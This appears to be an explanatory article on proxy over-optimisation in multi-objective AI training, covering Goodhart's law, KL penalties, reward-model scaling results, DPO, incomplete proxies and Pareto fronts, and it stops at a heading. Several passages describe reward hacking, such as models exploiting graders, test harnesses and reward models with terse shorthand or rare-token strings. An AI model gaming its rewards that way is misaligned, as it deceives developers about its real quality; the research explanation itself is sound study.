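# Proxy over-optimisation when AI systems are tuned on several objectives: Goodhart's law, Pareto fronts and changing weights

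## What are a proxy, an objective weight and Goodhart's law?

Proxy over-optimisation is a failure that occurs when people steer a system by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want (the true objective). Both improve for a while, but past some point the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls. Economists and social scientists described this pattern in the 1970s, in central banking, schooling and police work. AI developers run into it because their training methods are very good at raising whatever number the developers pick. Developers also tend to pick several numbers at once, such as a correctness check and a length target, and must then decide how much each should count.

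Suppose a developer trains a language model to solve mathematics problems and rewards it for right answers and short responses. The developer's true objective is something like a model whose working a student or engineer can follow and rely on, and which doesn't use too much computing time. The developer can't measure that directly. But a computer can check thousands of times an hour whether the last line matches an answer key, and count the response's tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so the developer uses these two measurements as proxies.

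### The training loop

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the actions are responses and the policy is the model itself. In each round of training, the policy receives a problem and writes several responses. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less probable. The reward is the only way to include what the developer wants in this process.

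For mathematics, a simple program can supply the reward by extracting the final answer, comparing it with the answer key and returning 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For computer code, a set of tests supplies the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on such "verifiable rewards" as the newest part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

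Other qualities have no answer key. To reward clear explanation, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human judgements. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, then fits a score r to each response so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert describes it, consists of training a model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human preferences and then optimising the first model against the second. If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, each should be preferred half the time, and a response that scores two points higher than another should be preferred in about 88% of comparisons. Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no person has read, which developers need because annotators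 could not keep up with the training loop. Most of the scores in a training run are therefore extrapolations.

In the mathematics example, the learned score and the answer key are both proxies. The key is certainly less noisy, but it accepts lucky guesses and right answers that rest on wrong working.

Each round of training carries the model a little further from where it started. Developers track how far with the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the tuned policy π with the starting policy π₀:

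KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over responses y that the tuned model writes.

Suppose that on some problem the starting model writes out its working 80% of the time and gives a bare answer 20% of the time, and that training reverses the proportions. The divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. It would be zero if the two models behaved identically. The divergence is only loosely a distance, because measuring from the tuned model to the starting one generally gives a different figure from measuring the other way. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to discourage the model from moving far from its starting behaviour. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that a very large divergence can be a sign of a bug or a broken model. The divergence doesn't measure whether the model improved. A model that went from bare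 answers to full working, in the same proportions, would also score 0.83.

One gap remains in the loop: what counts as a high reward? A score of 0.8 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for this kind of training, settles the matter by comparison. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives response i an *advantage* of

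A_i = (R_i − mean of R_1, …, R_G) / (standard deviation of R_1, …, R_G).

Responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. If every response in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the reward-driven part of the update.

### What a weight is for

GRPO in this form needs a single reward R for each response, and the mathematics example has two. The formula that turns several reward channels into one number is an *aggregation rule*, and the simplest is *linear scalarisation*:

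R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

where r_k is the reward from channel k, w_k is its weight, and K is the number of channels. Let correctness be 1 or 0, and let brevity be 1 minus the length divided by 1,000 tokens, for responses up to that length. The table follows four invented responses to one problem through the arithmetic. Correctness has a weight of 1 throughout, and only the weight on brevity changes.

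| Response | Correctness | Brevity | R (brevity weight 0.5) | Advantage | R (brevity weight 2) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 800 tokens | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | +0.75 | 1.40 | −0.29 |
| Right, 400 tokens | 1 | 0.6 | 1.30 | +1.19 | 2.20 | +1.26 |
| Wrong, 600 tokens | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −1.24 | 0.80 | −1.45 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.80 | +0.48 |

Training with the heavier weight on brevity makes the quick wrong guess more probable and the long right answer less probable. The weights determine how many tokens a right answer is worth. At a brevity weight of 0.5, a right answer is worth 2,000 tokens, more than the whole brevity scale, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one. At a weight of 2, a right answer is worth only 500 tokens, so the wrong guess outscores the longest right answer, which is 700 tokens longer.

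A developer sets a weight to express how much of one aim to give up for another, but the weight multiplies a proxy. For example, a developer who thinks correctness matters twice as much as brevity might set w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. These weights apply to key matches and token counts, which are measured in arbitrary units. If the developer divides length by 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the same weight penalises each token half as much.

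### Goodhart's law

Central banks faced a similar problem in the early 1970s. Their final objective was to control inflation, and they began to target an intermediate quantity, the amount of money in the economy, which they hoped would be easier to manage. In *Goodhart's law*, a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart (2018) recalls that each country, including the United Kingdom, tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 could explain some of the damage, but the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had targeted.

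Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart himself described the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Despite its name, the law describes only a tendency, without giving a threshold or a rate.

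The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997) discusses the audit of British universities and follows *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (Hoskin, 1996), which says that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Lambert credits the better-known sentence to Hoskin, but FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on research practice, places it on page 308 of Strathern's paper.

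The psychologist Donald Campbell arguably had the idea before any of them, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) acknowledge in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Campbell (1976) argues in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. One of his examples resembles the training of a language model. In Texarkana, outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to the particular items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests might well indicate achievement under normal teaching, but lose that value when the score becomes the goal.

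Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more exact about what breaks, which is the relationship between two quantities. The target itself may go exactly where the controller pushes it, as the Texarkana scores did. The relationship breaks down differently in an economy and in a training run. In an economy, people who know about the target have a reason to change their behaviour. With GRPO, nobody needs such a motive, because the algorithm raises the probability of any response that beats its group's average, whether the high score came from the response's quality or from a flaw in the scoring procedure.

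### Over-optimisation and overfitting

*Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where further gains on it start to lower the true objective. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the stage at which more optimisation merely stops helping. Over-optimisation often results in *reward hacking*, where responses score well on the proxy and badly on the true objective.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Lambert distinguishes the two by what the diverging curves measure. In overfitting, both curves show the same quantity on different data. A model that had memorised the answers to its practice problems would match the key on those problems and miss it on new ones. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at the proxy, on new problems as well as old ones, and the fault lies in the proxy. For example,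 training might lead the mathematics model to write its working in a shorthand that no student can follow, while its answers still match the key and its responses are still short, even on new problems.

If the developer sets aside some problems and scores them in the usual way, the results will reveal overfitting but not the shorthand. Detecting the shorthand requires a different measure, such as having a mathematician read a sample of the responses. Lambert's similar examples include long, confident answers that get high scores from a reward model without helping anyone, and strings of rare tokens that happen to trigger high scores.

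Overfitting and over-optimisation are harder to separate when the reward is itself a learned model. A reward model can overfit the human comparisons it was trained on, which Lambert lists among the possible sources of error, and this can then cause over-optimisation in the policy. He also calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, because a learned reward never captures the whole goal. That seems too strong. An imperfect reward guarantees a gap between proxy and goal, but developers may stop training before that gap leads to over-optimisation, and researchers have been able to measure how much training it takes.

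### Conflicting objectives and failing proxies

The obvious way to fix a bad metric is to add another. Campbell, drawing on studies of Soviet industry, described factories that made their heaviest goods when planners judged them by weight (the largest nails, say) and the easiest goods to make when planners judged them by number (the smallest). A planner might then measure both weight and number. Campbell reported that he and many others assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, but that Ridgeway, another writer on performance measures, doubted it. Developers who add reward channels make the same assumption as Campbell. How far it holds depends on the kind of problem they face.

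Some objectives conflict even when measured perfectly. For example, a hard problem may take 800 tokens of working, so a developer who limits the working to 300 will lose some right answers. The developer can compare the available results, including the Pareto front (the results where improving one objective would worsen another), and choose among them. A tutoring company and a maker of pocket calculators might reasonably choose differently.

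In the shorthand case, by contrast, correctness and brevity rise together, so the two channels show no conflict. Legibility gets worse, but neither channel measures it. Nobody chose that result, and no view about the relative importance of correctness and brevity would justify it. Different weights might reduce the damage, but the developer would still be choosing among results using the same two faulty scores. Somebody has to notice the error with another measure, then fix the proxy or stop optimising for it.

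A single training run can involve both a real trade-off between objectives and a failure of a proxy, and it may not be possible to distinguish them from the reward curves alone. Suppose that measured correctness drops as responses get shorter. The shorter responses may really be less correct, and the developer may be willing to accept that for the sake of brevity. Or the answers may have become so terse that the checking program can no longer extract them, in which case the model is solving as many problems as before and the apparent trade-off is a fault in the checker.

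## Why does pushing a proxy harder eventually hurt the goal behind it?

A single proxy can fail without any conflict between objectives, so the mechanisms are easiest to see with one reward channel and no weights. Developers choose a proxy because it has tracked the true objective so far, meaning that high-scoring responses were mostly good. Training then searches for higher scores and finds some responses unlike any the developers examined when choosing the proxy. The true objective may then lag behind the proxy or fall, depending on how the two diverge.

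### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of selection, a regulator wants a high value of some goal but can see only a metric, and so keeps the states of a system in which the metric passes a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the relationship between the metric and the goal collapse. They describe four kinds of Goodhart effect, each with a counterpart in language model training, where the reward is the metric and the responses are the states.

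*Regressional* effects come from noise. A reward model's score reflects both the response's quality and random error. The top-scoring response out of a hundred probably ranks first because of both, so it is usually good but not as good as its score suggests.

*Extremal* effects occur when selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the longer answer was always the better one in the comparisons people made, the reward model may learn to give more points for more words. The policy may then learn to write answers longer than any in the data, where extra words no longer help. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a learned relationship that was too simple from one that changes past some boundary. A reward model that extends a straight line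 beyond its data has learned too simple a relationship, whereas a checking program that stops reading after 2,000 tokens creates a boundary, because nothing written after that point affects the score.

*Causal* effects occur when someone raises the metric without acting on whatever connected it to the goal. Gao and colleagues point out that length can be an example here too. Being informative may make answers both longer and better. A policy that learns to add words without adding information then gets a higher score for answers that are no better. In this case length never improved quality, whereas in the extremal case it did up to a point, but the human comparisons could look identical in both cases.

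*Adversarial* effects occur when another agent exploits the metric to serve its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial officials in India whose bounty on dead cobras gave people a reason to breed them. Gao and colleagues did not expect these effects in their experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their results might no longer hold once models could do so. More recently, Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes models that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. It is debatable whether such models have goals of their own in the way the cobra breeders did. Their behaviour also fits the causal kind, which includes setting the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

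The four kinds often occur together, but they don't all do the same damage. For instance, well-behaved noise alone never makes the goal fall.

### Selecting on a noisy proxy

Suppose the goal G follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy M equals G plus independent noise with the same distribution. Variances add, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. We then generate many responses and keep the 1% with the highest proxy scores.

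The top 1% of any normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The surviving responses therefore have an average proxy score of 2.67 × 1.41, or about 3.8. To find how much of that is quality, use the formula for the expected goal at a given proxy score (with both means at zero):

E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

Selection favours quality and luck in proportion to their variances. The two variances are equal here, so the goal score is on average half the proxy score, or about 1.9. The same calculation gives these averages for weaker and stronger selection, in standard deviations of the goal.

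| Share of responses kept | Proxy score | Goal score | Goal score if selected on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The goal score keeps rising as selection gets stricter, but it falls further behind the proxy score. Gao and colleagues, who give a general version of the formula, conclude that the goal would always increase with the proxy if this were the only effect. Regressional effects therefore make the goal score lower than the proxy score suggests, but they don't cause over-optimisation.

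Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest of the four to correct, since Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment. Both are right, the first about selecting responses and the second about predicting their quality. A developer who knows the variances can halve every score and get an unbiased forecast of quality. But if every response has the same amount of noise, halving the scores doesn't change their order, so the same responses are selected.

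### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

The reassuring result depends on normal noise, in which extreme errors are very rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are an example. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is most likely that one of them is enormous, rather than both being fairly large. If a reward model's errors have a heavy tail and the true quality of responses doesn't, the highest scores are almost entirely error.

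*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law holds. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores among the top proxy scores go with lower values of the goal.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for responses selected by a threshold on the proxy. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, moderate selection raises the average quality of the surviving responses. As the threshold keeps rising, that average falls back to the average of the whole population, which is what picking responses at random would give.

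A KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from the starting model, can fail to prevent this. Many developers hope it will work because they assume that a policy that stays close to the starting model can't exploit the reward model very badly. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the starting model, then for any reward target, however high, and any divergence limit, however small, some policy meets both.

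Their proof builds the policy by making very rare, very high-scoring responses slightly less rare. For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. The new policy behaves like the starting model, except that it produces errors above t with probability 10/t.

- With t = 1,000, the probability of such a response rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average error rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is about 0.15.
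- With t = 100,000, the probability rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to one in ten thousand. The average error again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0024.

The gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0024 could raise its average by only about 0.07. Kwa and colleagues show that the possible rise in the average of any light-tailed quantity is limited in this way, and shrinks to zero as the divergence does. So when the true objective is light-tailed and the error isn't, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward while doing no better than the starting model on the true objective. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

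The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty, and they note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the catastrophe. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

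To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence (the natural-logarithm unit) and raise reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, but it found no sign of the heavy tail required for the catastrophe.

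Researchers keep observing over-optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails, which together with independence should guarantee good results. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails, because the features that earn undeserved points may also make responses worse. Even unbiased errors can cause problems if they depend on quality. Suppose that a reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly and makes random errors only on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses with lucky errors, so stricter selection eventually stops improving quality. Whether a proxy is safe to push therefore depends on more than the shape of the error's tail.

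### Measuring where the goal turns

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement of over-optimisation in language models. Asking people to judge responses throughout hundreds of training runs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies alone and used the gold model to check the results.

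They optimised the proxy score in two ways. The first was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it shifts the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The second was reinforcement learning, which does change the parameters. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

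Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b take different values for each method and depend on the proxy model. Roughly, a describes how quickly optimisation improves the gold score and b how quickly that improvement decays. Simple calculus gives the point at which further optimisation starts to hurt. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at

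d = a / 2b.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, or

d = exp(a/b − 1).

Both points are maxima as long as b is positive. The gold score at the peak is a²/4b for best-of-n and b exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, best-of-n loses all its gains and returns to the starting policy's score at d = a/b, twice the distance to the peak. Reinforcement learning does so at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance to its peak.

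The reinforcement-learning peak is very sensitive to the ratio of the constants. If a/b rises from 3 to 4, the best-of-n peak moves from d = 1.5 to d = 2, but the reinforcement-learning peak moves from about d = 7.4 to about d = 20. A developer who makes a small error in estimating the constants could therefore make a large error in predicting the reinforcement-learning peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold near the start of training.

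Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores and later peaks. In the reinforcement-learning runs, one value of the coefficient *a* fitted proxies of every size, and only *b* fell as the proxies grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

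A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL as best-of-n in these experiments, so a developer can't apply one method's safe limit to the other. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

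Gao and colleagues interpret the curves using the four kinds of Goodhart effect. They attribute some of the shortfall in a to regressional effects and most of the b term to extremal effects, as the policy moves away from the responses on which the proxy was accurate. Their reasoning for b is sound up to a point, since independent normal noise can't make the gold score fall. But the experiment didn't separate extremal effects from errors that depend on quality, which could produce the same downturn.

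The gold model is also a proxy. The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the further gap between annotators' choices and what people want. The proxy and gold models shared an architecture, so they may make some of the same errors, which the gold score would not show. The values of a and b are specific to this setup, but researchers have since found the same rise and fall in a different family of training methods.

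### Direct preference methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. This might seem to prevent over-optimisation, because there is no reward model to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods (IPO and SLiC) on a summarisation task. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint, and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak constraints, most runs did best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The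 smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the downturn.

The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports a rise and fall in win rate, but doesn't show which formula describes it. The win rates also rely on GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for human ones.

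The cause seems to be that the comparisons don't determine how likely every response should be. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so any policy that never produces B minimises it. One such policy produces A half the time and C the other half.

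This policy fits the data perfectly, but its average true reward is 0.5, down from the starting model's 0.675 (0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5). The comparison contained no information about C, and the loss didn't stop probability from moving there. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the same error can involve far more of them. Liu and colleagues add a term that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred responses, which moves all the probability to A in the example. DPO already includes a form of KL regularisation, but they argue that this changes only the size of the update from each comparison, while the added term also changes the update's direction.

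### Retraining the reward model in rounds

If the trouble comes from responses that the reward model has never seen, developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict how much this would help. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, that a fresh reward model starts each round with the same a and b, and that the distances simply add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

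R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining therefore adds bd log k. Each extra round adds less than the one before, so going from one round to two adds about 0.69bd, but going from three to four adds only about 0.29bd. The rounds also don't change the a term, so in this model they don't reduce regressional effects.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, but for most methods the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

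The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting each round from the original model. Pooling gives later reward models more data, which helps on its own. But reward models trained only on comparisons from the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh data must have helped too. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds that restarted from the original model, it stayed positive even at high divergences.

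Continuing from the previous round's policy was much less successful. Policies that over-optimised in an early round rarely recovered, even though later reward models were better, and the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Starting each round from a blend of old and new parameters worked better, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

Wolf and colleagues did not directly test the formula with log k, because they restarted from the original model and so the distances don't accumulate. Their results agree with the formula on diminishing returns, though their models were very small by current standards. The evidence supports retraining as a way to reduce over-optimisation, but developers still need to take care in the first round if they plan to build on its policy.

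### Proxies that leave something out

A reward may also perfectly measure everything it covers and still omit something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a person values, where the person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of them. The machine improves the proxy step by step for as long as it can. The attributes compete for shared resources, so once those resources are used up, having more of one attribute means having less of another.

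In this model, if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, shift the freed resources to an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the process wouldn't have settled.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, partly because well-being is hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, and no attribute can fall below zero (these numbers are an illustration). Utility starts at 16. As the system moves resources into revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all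 four attributes equal 5. The proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two attributes are zero. By then utility has fallen to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The early improvement is real, because revenue and engagement had been too low. But the proxy keeps rising after utility peaks. The designers would see the score rise from 2 to 10 and then to 14, and could not tell from the score which part of the rise had increased utility.

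The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Utility and resource use must both increase with every attribute. It must also be impossible to keep utility above a given level while any attribute grows or shrinks without limit, so that a huge surplus of one attribute can't make up for a collapse in another. (Formally, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact for every u.) Finally, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example it can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1.

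In the mathematics example from the start, the reward includes correctness and brevity but not legibility. Explaining a step takes tokens, and the model is rewarded for using fewer, so legibility and brevity compete for the same resource, as the theorem requires. If clear working also helped the model reach right answers, the reward for correctness would partly favour legibility too, and there might be much less pressure to remove it. The theorem applies to the extent that the omitted quality uses a resource that could otherwise raise the proxy score.

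Adding another metric may not fix a bad one, because the theorem holds for a proxy that includes any number of attributes short of all of them. Optimising a reward with nine good channels can drive a tenth quality to its minimum, even if the way the channels are combined causes no failures. Adding channels helps only if they cover the qualities that optimisation would otherwise sacrifice, and the developer may not know what those are.

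### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Could a developer choose a proxy for which none of this can happen? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the question precise. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its average under another. Given a set of policies, the two reward functions are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

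J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy but worsens the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy can never lower the true objective.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

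The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first scores 1 on the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. A change that raises the proxy by 0.1 can therefore lower the true value by 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum, with weights set by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Policies can vary those frequencies continuously, so unless the two rewards agree on every direction of change, some small adjustment will raise one and lower the other. The problem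 remains even among policies that are close to the best on the proxy.

For any finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always at least one unhackable pair of rewards that isn't trivial in this way. If a developer compares ten saved versions of a model, for example, the proxy might rank all ten without contradicting the true objective, even if it would contradict it on other policies. But the theorem guarantees only that some such pair exists, not that the developer's proxy and true objective form one. Checking would require measuring the true value of all ten versions, which takes a lot of work, and the proxy could still contradict the objective once an eleventh was added.

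Optimising a hackable proxy may do no harm. A pair of rewards is hackable if they rank just two policies in opposite orders, however small the loss and even if training would never go near those policies. The proxies in the experiments by Gao and colleagues were all imperfect, but training against them improved the gold score for a considerable distance. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and call for work on when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

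*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

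The choice of definition affects when a developer would notice a problem. On the best-of-n curve, over-optimisation begins at the peak, d = a/2b. If the starting model is the base policy, reward hacking in the *Correlated Proxies* sense begins only at d = a/b, when all the gains have been lost. A developer who checks only that the tuned model still beats the original would miss the decline between these two points.

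## What does a Pareto front show, and what can it hide?

A developer who tunes on several proxies ends up with many candidate models, from runs with different weights or from different stages of one run. Before deciding how much each proxy should count, the developer can discard any candidate if another scores at least as well on every proxy and better on at least one. The scores of the remaining candidates form the Pareto front.

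### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

Suppose a developer has five checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and scores each for helpfulness and safety with two reward models. The scores, invented for this example, run from 0 to 1.

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness proxy | Safety proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.60 |

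One model *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates E because their helpfulness scores are equal and B's safety score is higher. C also dominates E, with higher scores on both. No checkpoint dominates A, B, C or D, since moving between those four always trades helpfulness against safety. These four are the *Pareto set*, and their pairs of scores are the *Pareto front*.

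Researchers often reduce a front to one number, the *hypervolume*. With two objectives, they pick a reference point that is worse than every candidate and draw a rectangle from it to each one. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With the origin as the reference point, A's rectangle covers 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. B adds a strip of 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and C and D add 0.065 and 0.05, so the hypervolume is 0.735. E adds nothing, because it lies inside B's rectangle.

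Hypervolume depends on the reference point, so values from different papers are rarely comparable. Measured from (0.5, 0.5), the hypervolume falls to 0.085 and D contributes nothing, because its safety score only equals the reference value. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so a smaller figure is better.

A measured front also shows only the best trade-offs that the developer's training procedure reached. Rame and colleagues point out that the true front is unknown in real applications, because better data or a different algorithm might improve every score at once.

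The word "Pareto" sometimes implies even less. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes a method that aims for a *Pareto stationary* point, where no small change to the model's parameters would improve every objective. The method produces a single model, and a larger change to its parameters might still improve every objective.

### Four ways to produce a front

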